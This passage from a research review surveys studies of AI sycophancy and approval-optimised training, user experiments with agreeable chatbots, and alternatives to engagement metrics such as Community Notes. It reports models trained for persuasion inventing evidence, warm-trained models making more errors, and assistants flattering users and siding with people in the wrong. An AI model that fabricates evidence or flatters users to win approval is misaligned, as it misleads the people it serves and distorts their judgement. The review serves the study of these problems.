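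Stronger training can have a much larger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The reward was the increase in a simulated juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. After 100 training steps with a sceptical juror, invented pieces of evidence had risen from about one per trial to more than six.

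Honest methods such as logical argument also swayed the juror, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication. The researchers got the best trade-off when they subtracted points for dishonest methods, told the model which methods were acceptable and first trained it on a few clean examples. Some of the fabrications were probably mistakes rather than lies, because the trained models had also become worse at recognising unsupported claims when asked about them directly.

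### Warmth and factual errors

Training for approval can also introduce errors by changing the tone of answers. Han and colleagues tested a reward for heart emojis at Meta, and it made the assistant bubblier. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) examined the effect of a warmer style alone, without a reward or raters.

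Researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer tone while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to write like the new versions. The warm models gave more wrong answers than the originals on all four tests.

| Test | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
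| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

Error rates, originally between 4% and 35%, rose by 7.4 percentage points overall. The increase was 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of the averages for ordinary questions, presumably because it reflects harder conditions.

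Several controls suggest that warmth is responsible:

- The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below.
- The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length left an increase of 7.0 points.
- Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.
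- Telling a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

Warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. For instance, the rewriting instructions specified validating language as well as friendliness, and a model that learns to validate users may correct them less often. The experiment does not rule out a model that is both friendly and frank, but a developer would have to train for that deliberately.

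The scores for standard knowledge tests are a practical warning. A company that checked only those would conclude that its new personality was harmless.

### Where sycophancy enters training

Two studies from late 2026 found a more complicated pattern than a large increase in sycophancy at the stage where a model learns from people's preferences. Such an increase would be expected if approval training were the main source of sycophancy.

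In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta's AI laboratory, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguished justified agreement from agreement with claims that call for correction. They first examined which answers people had preferred in three sets of ratings. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on two answers, the preferred answer was more agreeable 28% of the time and less agreeable 20% of the time. Preferences for agreement were often strongest where the user was right.

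The datasets differed most when the user had made an invalid moral claim. In those cases, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while annotators in five countries favoured the less agreeable one by 2 points. The public's votes are closer to the ratings that a company collects from its own users, so a reward built from those ratings may carry more of this bias than one built from paid annotators' choices.

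The team next tested rewards from an automated judge. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write a scoring guide for each. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with its guide and another with a guide that favoured the opposite.

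After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the guides that emphasised the values and 36.9% with their opposites, compared with 37.9% for a neutral judge. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values and had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. But the researchers had picked these values to produce an effect. With 20 values chosen at random, some gaps went the other way.

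Placing a short profile of the user before the question had a larger effect, without any further training. It raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. These results support OpenAI's observation that memory can make sycophancy worse, although the profiles were synthetic and real memories may be sparser.

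In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to track sycophancy in three open models throughout training. By the end of instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, each already had at least 92% of the sycophancy it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. One of the largest late increases came after preference training, in a final stage that rewarded answers a computer could check. During that stage, OLMo 3 went from agreeing with users' opinions 82% of the time to 94%.

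These results suggest that removing approval from training would not remove sycophancy, but they don't show that an approval reward is harmless. The three models learned from their developers' preference data, not from the thumbs-up or heart ratings of a product's users. A company that adds a strong new reward could still make an already agreeable model more sycophantic. That fits the history of GPT-4o, which was too agreeable even before the April 2025 update.

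### How far each experiment supports a causal claim

To show that a reward causes harm, an experiment must compare two copies of a model trained identically except for the reward. The table shows how closely each training experiment meets this standard and who supplied the approval.

| Experiment | Models | Source of approval | Who judged the harm | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Small | Simulated users | Partly GPT-4o-mini | Before and after, and between types of user |
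| El and Zou | Small | GPT-4o-mini playing 20 people | GPT-4o | Before and after |
| Wei and colleagues | Small | Simulated juror | The same model as the juror | Before and after, and with penalties |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Small to leading | Predictions trained on real people | Automated fact-checker | With and without the reward |
| Han and colleagues | Meta's assistant | Real users' hearts | Helpfulness and safety scores | Three weights on hearts |
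| Ibrahim and colleagues | Small to leading | None | GPT-4o | Original, warm and cold |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Small | Automated judge | A separate automated grader | Opposite scoring guides |

The experiment with opposite scoring guides isolates the effect of the reward most cleanly, though a machine gave the approval. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the best evidence involving people, because the same models became more persuasive and less accurate when their replies were selected for reward. Han and colleagues tested a commercial product live, with at least a million prompts for each version, and found that side effects grew with the weight on hearts. Together, the three studies support a causal claim, but the measured changes in accuracy and agreement are only two or three percentage points.

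Williams and colleagues also showed a causal link within their simulation, because the model's behaviour towards each group followed what that group rewarded. Outside the simulation, the experiment shows only that targeted manipulation is possible. Later studies add more realistic tasks, real listeners and better controls, but none has tested whether targeting occurs when real users give the ratings.

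El and Zou's evidence is weaker because they didn't train a copy of the model on randomly chosen messages for comparison. Any further training on a model's own writing might change how often it invents figures. Ibrahim and colleagues had such a control, but they isolated the effect of a warm style, not of training for approval. Meta's assistant trained on heart reactions did take on a warmer tone, but nobody has measured whether it also made more factual errors.

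Automated audiences and judges can also share blind spots. If Wei and colleagues' juror missed an invented fact, the same model might miss it again when auditing the trial, and the count would be too low. El and Zou suggest that simulated results might be too pessimistic, because real users could use outside knowledge to spot and penalise fabrications. Listeners in Hackenburg and colleagues' later experiments rarely noticed falsehoods, so real users may seldom penalise false political claims. They should penalise a failed booking more often, because a real traveller would eventually discover it, while a simulated user in a two-turn chat never does.

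None of these experiments trained a model directly on whether people came back the next day, the measure on which the flattering version of GPT-4o reportedly did best. Testing this would require real users to use two versions of a model over several weeks, with the versions differing only in the reward used to train them. At present, only the companies that run the assistants could do this.

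## Experiments on the users of agreeable assistants

An assistant that agrees too readily affects social cohesion only if its agreement changes what users think or how they treat other people. Psychologists and economists have tested this by randomly assigning people to more or less agreeable assistants. They usually vary agreeableness by instructing the model rather than training it to win approval, so their experiments measure how agreement affects users, regardless of what causes the model to agree.

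### Advice on personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 language models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. When the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models still took the poster's side 51% of the time.

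The team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute and read one reply. In the third, 800 people chatted with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. One version of the instructions for that chat treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other treated them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

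Afterwards, people rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, improving the situation or changing their own behaviour. The table gives the estimated difference between the agreeing and disapproving versions, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own past conflict (800 people) |
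|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People who discussed a real conflict with the agreeing model were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In the imagined disputes, people also wrote to the other person. Half of those who had read an agreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a disapproving one.

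The other model told people they had behaved badly, so these differences combine the effect of agreement with the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral model because readers often took neutral replies as approval. Greater conviction is also not always a mistake. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and someone who was treated badly may be right not to apologise.

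### Agreement and human company

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an agreeable assistant with a neutral one. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who used the agreeable assistant expected it to take more effort to make that person understand them (0.18 SD). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD).

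A longer experiment randomly assigned 1,364 people to an agreeable, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. Users of the agreeable assistant were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, but they spent as much time with other people, felt as well understood by them and showed as much intellectual humility.

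The paper's title combines two results that the researchers measured separately, expected effort after one conversation and satisfaction over three weeks. The satisfaction result was exploratory. People without an assistant did not answer the weekly surveys about it, so the agreeable assistant may have lowered satisfaction, or the neutral one may have raised it. The researchers also chose topics in which the user was doing something questionable, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so the difference may be smaller in everyday use.

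In a further experiment with 1,099 people, users who had one conversation with the agreeable assistant about a conflict did not blame the other person more than users of the neutral assistant did, and were no less likely to consider that person's perspective. This suggests that criticism from the disapproving model may account for part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found, although they asked about repair, not blame.

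When 500 people tried all three styles without knowing which was which, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) found a similar division in Reddit discussions of ChatGPT. The flattery irritated many users, while some who were isolated or dealing with trauma deliberately sought affirmation.

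### Warning labels

If people knew that an assistant tended to flatter them, they might discount its advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people who each discussed a real dispute with the same agreeable version of GPT-4o. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI. A third group's banner added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A fourth group's banner also warned of harm to relationships and well-being.

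The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two explicit labels lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 SD and made users less likely to say they would return. Users' belief that they were right fell by 0.08 and 0.09 SD, which could be chance. Their willingness to repair the relationship hardly changed.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels may offer a false sense of protection, but the evidence is less conclusive for users' belief that they are right. The team had set 0.15 SD as the smallest effect worth detecting, and the confidence intervals for the explicit labels include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20 SD. Labels are still unlikely to solve the problem. By a rough calculation, the agreeing model in Cheng and colleagues' live chats raised this belief by about 0.6 SD compared with the disapproving one, so a reduction of 0.20 SD would undo only about a third of the difference.

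Another approach is to change the model. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model imagine the other people in a dispute and judge which answers each would reject. They then trained it to prefer answers that everyone could accept. On Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the share of answers siding with the poster fell from 75% to 34%. This is a large change in the model's verdicts, but it doesn't show whether users become more willing to apologise.

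### Political opinions and other decisions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people in total, on how agreeable chatbots affect political opinions. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, people discussed gun control with an ordinary chatbot, one told to validate their view, or one told to question it. A control group talked about cats and dogs. Later experiments added abortion, immigration and healthcare, and used newer models.

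Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. When the third experiment separated facts from validation, one-sided facts caused most of the change in opinions, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. A developer who removed the validation but kept the one-sided facts could leave most of the political effect in place.

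Selective evidence can mislead even someone who reasons well. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked people to work out a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. In a made-up version of the task, a user thinks the rule is "rising even numbers" when it is really "any rising numbers". The user starts at 50% confidence and sees three examples, each twice as likely under the first rule as under the second. If the examples were a fair sample, the odds would become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89% confidence. But if the chatbot picks them to fit the user's idea, they are not evidence for it, and confidence should stay at 50%.

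In the experiment, 105 people used an ordinary chatbot, and their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points. The effect was indistinguishable from that of a chatbot told to confirm the user's idea.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest, how much money to share and whether to support a public policy. People said which way they were leaning, then decided after chatting with an ordinary assistant, a more sycophantic one or no assistant.

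The ordinary assistant gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet chatting with it narrowed the gap between the average choices of people with opposite leanings by 0.22 SD, compared with no chat. For example, suppose people inclined to keep their money share €2 without a chat and €2.50 after one, while generous people share €6 without a chat and €5.50 after one. The gap has narrowed from €4 to €3. The more sycophantic assistant narrowed the gap less, but did not widen it compared with no chat.

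Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even slanted advice contains useful information, and that users allow for the usual amount of slant. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant also made people more accurate. These results conflict less with the political experiments than they seem to. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje's team found no effect from standard models and only some shifts from models told to agree or disagree. Decisions about investments or sharing money may also involve less pride than a quarrel with a friend.

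Users also rated the more sycophantic assistant as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In the experiments where people preferred agreement, the alternatives were neutral, disapproving or challenging models. Users may therefore like a moderate amount of agreement best. If so, a company that follows their ratings would have a reason not to exceed that amount. Across 102 other models, the researchers found no trend towards greater sycophancy. However, users in OpenAI's tests preferred the flattering GPT-4o update, so user ratings may not reliably limit sycophancy.

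### The month-long ChatGPT trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI studied a longer period of use, asking 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. All nine resulting groups used ChatGPT.

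The table separates the comparisons between assigned groups from the correlation with time spent. It gives the March 2025 paper's differences in points, on a scale of 1 to 4 for loneliness and 1 to 5 for dependence.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text (assigned) | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice instead of text (assigned) | −0.03 | −0.11 |
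| Personal instead of open-ended topics (assigned) | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| More time per day (chosen by the user) | Higher | Higher |

The differences between the randomly assigned groups are small, and adjusting for time spent weakens the random comparison because voice itself increased use, from 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the engaging voice. People who chatted for six minutes by text may therefore have been keener on the chatbot than people who chatted that long by voice, so the adjusted analysis may compare different kinds of people.

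People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and socialising less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels, but this is only a correlation. Chatting may have taken time from friends, but loneliness may also have led people to use ChatGPT more, for example after a friend moved away that month. The trial had no group that used no chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier overall. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain the small average changes over the month.

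The trial did not vary how much the assistant agreed with people. It is more informative about the effects of optimising for time spent. People used the engaging voice for longer than the neutral one, so a company that wanted people to spend more time with its assistant would choose the engaging voice. However, comparisons between the assigned groups give no clear sign that this voice harmed users.

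*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and MIT, analysed over 3 million real ChatGPT conversations. It found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, so an average across all users could hide harm to this group.

### Receptiveness and sycophancy

A tactful answer can resemble a sycophantic one. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agreement from conversational receptiveness, which means showing that one is willing to engage thoughtfully with a view one may reject. A receptive person might tell a friend, "I understand why you were angry, but I still think you were wrong to shout." Earlier research links receptiveness to less conflict and more willingness to talk with people who disagree.

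Common measures of social sycophancy count features such as validation, positive language and indirectness, many of which also make an answer receptive. To test the overlap, Isley and colleagues had a language model rewrite human comments that told Reddit posters they were in the wrong. The rewritten comments were 1.5 standard deviations more receptive and kept the original verdict 97.9% of the time, but they scored much higher on sycophancy. A company that trained its assistant to score low on such a measure could make it rude without making its judgements more independent.

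In a preregistered experiment, 200 people rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. The preference was just as strong among people who thought the poster was in the wrong, so sympathy with the poster doesn't explain it. However, participants only rated written replies, and nobody tested whether posters who received them behaved better.

The team also measured agreement separately from tone. They described each dispute once in the user's own words and once from a neutral third-person viewpoint. A case scores 1 if the model blames the user less in the user's version, 0 if it blames them more and 0.5 if the verdict is the same. If 20 cases in 100 score 1, 10 score 0 and 70 score 0.5, the average is 0.55, a slight bias towards the user.

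Three leading models from 2026 scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so their verdicts hardly depended on who told the story. Instructing two of them to be more receptive raised their scores to 0.54 and 0.56. When the two models instead reached a verdict before revising the wording, they became much more receptive and scored 0.48 and 0.50.

This objection has little force against Cheng and colleagues' main experiments, which changed the verdict itself, but it does weaken their assumption that the forum was right, because Isley's participants thought the poster was in the wrong only 62% of the time. The objection matters more for the three-week experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues made the neutral assistant by using a second step to remove validating and affirming language, which may also have made it less receptive. Tact could therefore explain some of the difference in how well people felt understood.

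### From private conversations to public discourse

None of these experiments recorded how people later argued with someone who disagreed with them. The closest evidence is the messages in the imagined disputes, which contained fewer apologies after advice that agreed with the user. Rathje's team measured how extreme and certain people's political opinions were, but a person can hold a firm opinion and still be civil to opponents.

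An assistant could affect public debate without spreading any particular message. A feed can show the same hostile post to thousands of people, whereas an assistant's private answer affects others only through what the user says or does next. If assistants gave people on both sides of an issue only the facts that supported their existing views, each side could enter an argument more certain, and an audit of public posts would not show why. This is plausible, but the change in opinion would have to last after the conversation ended and the user encountered other sources.

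Assistants could also reduce division. Isley and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots that listened to people and engaged receptively with them reduced affective polarisation and made people more willing to talk to opponents. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that ordinary assistants can bring people's decisions closer together. Overall, the evidence suggests that strongly agreeable assistants can make people more certain in political discussions and personal quarrels, but not that assistants in general divide people.

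Friends and relatives may limit the damage by telling a user what the assistant left out. In the three-week experiment, people saw others as often as before, so they could still hear another view. But those who used the agreeable assistant were more willing to take their problems to it, and friends can correct a one-sided account only if they hear it.

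## Alternative targets in products, proposals and law

A company that stops optimising for engagement or approval needs another target. The main candidates are users' answers to surveys, the quality of the content, approval from people who usually disagree with each other, and long-term benefit to the user. Large platforms already use surveys and quality scores alongside engagement, and X uses approval across political divides to choose fact-checking notes. Optimising for long-term benefit is still mostly a proposal.

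### Four replacements for engagement

In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) judge a signal by how well it shows that a user values the content, how hard it is for posters to manipulate, and how accurately a company can predict it. Clicks are plentiful, so they are easy to predict, but clickbait shows that they are also easy to manipulate and a weak sign of what users value. The table compares the four replacements on similar grounds.

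| Target | How a company measures it | How people can game it | Data it needs | Whom it may disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | Asks a random sample of viewers and predicts everyone else's answers | The company can pick a question that suits it | Answers linked to each person's viewing history | People who rarely answer, and people whom popular posts attack |
| Content quality | Paid raters or a classifier score each post | Writers can copy the features that score well | Mostly the post itself | New publishers, and people with good reason to be angry |
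| Approval across divides | Compares the reactions of people who usually disagree | Organised groups can pose as the other side | Each rater's likely political leaning | Minorities outside the main divide, and people whose true claims one side rejects |
| Long-term benefit | Follow-up questions or experiments lasting a year or more | The company can pick an outcome that tracks its revenue | Weeks or months of information about a person's life | People who drop out of the follow-up or want something else from life |

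Random sampling gives surveys an advantage over likes, because a few very active users cannot dominate the answers. But survey answers are hard to predict. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation.

Quality scores need the least personal data because a post gets the same score whoever reads it. One of Facebook's scores reflects how much traffic a website gets from elsewhere. That score helps catch sites that depend on Facebook for their audience, but it could also hold back a new local newspaper.

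The other targets can require sensitive information. A platform that rewards approval from both sides has to work out which side each person is on. Settings that users control can also reveal sensitive information. According to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*, Pinterest can favour content that matches the body type, hair pattern or skin tone a user has chosen. This may help people find relevant pictures, but it also gives Pinterest a record that hints at their ethnicity.

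### What platforms have disclosed

Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2023 workshop with seven platforms, five of which were already using surveys about individual posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Facebook later added predictions of which posts people would dismiss or dislike, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. Several platforms reported privately that survey predictions correlated with long-term retention, but the workshop's organisers knew of no clear public evidence of this.

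Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which viewers rate how well a video matches their interests. When Meta's earlier rules of thumb classed a video as a good match, they were right about 48% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers was right 63% of the time. In tests with over 10 million users, ranking partly by this model's predictions increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. Violations of Meta's content rules fell by only 0.34%.

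A second Meta project shows how a survey can end up being used to pursue the old target. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared how well answers to three survey questions predicted whether someone would return the next day. Without any survey answers, the model was right 78% of the time. Adding answers about how likely people were to return for similar posts raised this to 83%, but adding answers about whether the video was worth their time made no difference.

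A 14-day ranking test then used predicted answers to the question about returning. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reports of bad content fell by 1.4% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. Users probably benefited from the last two changes. But a company that chooses survey questions by how well they predict retention will drop the one about whether the time was well spent and keep the one about coming back, which makes the survey another proxy for retention.

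The meaning of "satisfaction" can shift in the same way. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a video ranking system trained on questionnaire answers. In a live test, users' reported satisfaction and watch time both rose. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) reports a test of an addition to that system, but its "user satisfaction metrics" are retention, time in the app, watch time, views and actions such as likes. By that definition, people who watch for longer are more satisfied, even if they would say otherwise.

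None of these platforms has replaced engagement as a target. Meta's public description of its video ranking, *Facebook Video AI system*, still says that the system orders videos by predicting which ones a person is most likely to engage with.

### How Community Notes works

Community Notes is the largest test of selecting content by approval across divides. Contributors on X write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if contributors who normally disagree with each other rate it helpful. The system began in 2021 as Birdwatch, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar ones.

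Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the equation that predicts how a contributor *u* will rate a note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

**predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ**

- μ is the general tendency of contributors to rate notes as helpful.
- iᵤ is how lenient this contributor is.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the contributor and the note. Their product is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they clash.
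- iₙ is the helpfulness that remains after the other terms have explained what they can. This is the note's score.

The system finds the values that best fit all past ratings, and this reveals the main divide among contributors without anyone labelling them as left or right. The fitting process penalises large values of iₙ more than large viewpoint terms, so it attributes as much approval as possible to shared politics. X shows a note if its score is at least about 0.4.

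Suppose left-leaning contributors have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning ones +1, everyone is equally lenient (iᵤ = 0) and μ is 0.3. Leaving out the penalties, two invented notes with 20 ratings each would score as follows:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning contributors who found it helpful | 18 of 18 | 9 of 10 |
| Right-leaning contributors who found it helpful | 0 of 2 | 9 of 10 |
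| Share of all ratings that were helpful | 90% | 90% |
| Viewpoint of the note, fₙ | −0.5 | 0 |
| Score of the note, iₙ | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Shown on X | No | Yes |

For note A, the equation predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for left-leaning contributors and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for right-leaning ones, which matches their ratings. An early version of Birdwatch would have recommended both notes because it required only that 84% of ratings be helpful. A coordinated group could have exploited that rule by voting together. Under the newer rule, a group also needs support from people who usually vote differently. It could still create accounts that vote like the other side before rating the note it cares about.

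X publishes the ratings and the code, so outsiders can check its decisions. They can also use this information to estimate the political viewpoint attached to each contributor's ID.

### Accuracy, speed and coverage of notes

The notes that X shows are usually accurate. In a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, medical professionals judged 97% or 98% to be accurate (later papers report different figures). The study covered only that topic, and contributors wrote the notes before X let AI systems submit any.

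Notes also slow the spread of a post once they appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found a 46% drop in reposts and another that found an average reduction in spread of 62%. But *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that notes have typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. If a note cuts the remaining fifth by 46% to 62%, it prevents only about 9% to 12% of the post's total engagement.

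Writing and rating notes both take time. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that the first note on a misleading health post appeared after a median of 10.4 hours, and that reaching a verdict took another 7.2 hours. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that, across all topics, successful notes took a median of 6.2 hours from writing to approval, but an average of 21.7 hours because some took much longer. According to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, X responded to complaints about slowness by announcing a trial of a new scoring method in November 2025.

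Most notes never appear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 10% of them and later removed 30% of those after further ratings, which left 7% of the total. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful has broadly fallen since May 2024. Some of the rejected notes were no doubt wrong or unnecessary, but an accurate note also fails if too few people rate it or if one side dislikes what it says.

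Notes are least likely to reach helpful status in small language communities. *Community Notes* (2025), a comparison of languages, found 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes each. In 42 of these, no note had reached helpful status. Among the larger languages, the share of notes that reached it ranged from 6% in Polish to 24% in Serbian.

### AI-written notes

X began accepting notes from AI writers in September 2025. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report that these writers have since increased the daily number of helpful notes by 86%. In June 2026 the largest of them, the company's own Community Writer, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI.

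Contributors still decide which notes appear, and their time is now the main constraint. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that there were 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%. The total number of ratings therefore rose by only about 3%.

The rules for AI writers also create a new optimisation target. X calculates a "hit rate", which is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the total. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. Community Writer is therefore designed to predict which notes contributors will like, and it deletes those that seem likely to fail. This saves contributors' time, but it could remove an accurate note that one side rejects, or favour convincing notes over accurate ones. Requiring approval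 from both sides should limit the second problem, and a new study of the accuracy of AI-written notes would show how well it does.

### Proposals for assistants

Chatbot developers face a similar problem, because the answer a user approves of now may not be the one that helps them later. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that every developer offer at least one opt-in mode optimised for long-term well-being. Users would also choose a role for the assistant. A "concierge" carries out requests, a "collaborator" thinks a problem through with the user, and a "coach" challenges them and briefly explains why. The user could always overrule it.

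One of their examples is a person who keeps asking whether someone's ambiguous messages show romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but hearing it for weeks may stop the person from facing the situation. A rater who sees one answer at a time would never mark it down. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal that might do better:

1. The cheapest scores each answer for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. Researchers would first have to check that these features lead to better outcomes.
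2. A second model could learn to predict, from part of a conversation, how things will eventually turn out for the user.
3. The most expensive method compares whole series of conversations by their results, such as how much people regret a decision afterwards.

Results that arrive late are hard to learn from. If someone has 40 conversations in a month and then reports feeling better, the developer must use one score to estimate the effect of each conversation, separate from everything else that happened in that person's life.

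The proposal also needs more personal data than a thumbs-up does. It calls for follow-up questions to be voluntary and to collect as little as possible, but it also suggests that the assistant watch for signs of distress, lost sleep and growing dependence over time, which would mean analysing some of the most private things people tell it. Its defence is that developers already optimise for engagement and retention without anyone checking the long-term effects. This is a fair criticism of current practice, but it doesn't reduce how much data the new mode would need.

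Their paper argues for a goal, but they did not train a model. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic also states a goal. It asks Claude not to flatter people or encourage engagement and reliance that do not serve their real interests. Anthropic uses the document in training, but the text alone cannot show that the training works. OpenAI, for example, released the flattering GPT-4o update when its published rules already discouraged sycophancy.

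### Evidence from pluralistic preference training

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offer experimental evidence for the narrower goal of making a model's advice take account of everyone it affects. Their method, Pluralistic Preference Optimization, trains a model to prefer answers that everyone in a dispute could accept. It starts with ten varied answers to a user's account of a conflict. A frozen copy of the model then plays the user and the three other people it rates as most relevant, and each of these four people can veto any answer.

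For example, an academic asks whether to use AI to write reviews of conference papers. Advice to put self-care first might please the academic, but the papers' simulated authors would veto it.

The table gives average results for four small models from different developers, on questions kept out of their training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a user's stated intention to do harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
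| Tells both parties to the same conflict that they are not at fault | 62.9% | 26.6% |
| Difference from how often humans endorse the user on general advice questions (percentage points) | 17.8 | 8.0 |

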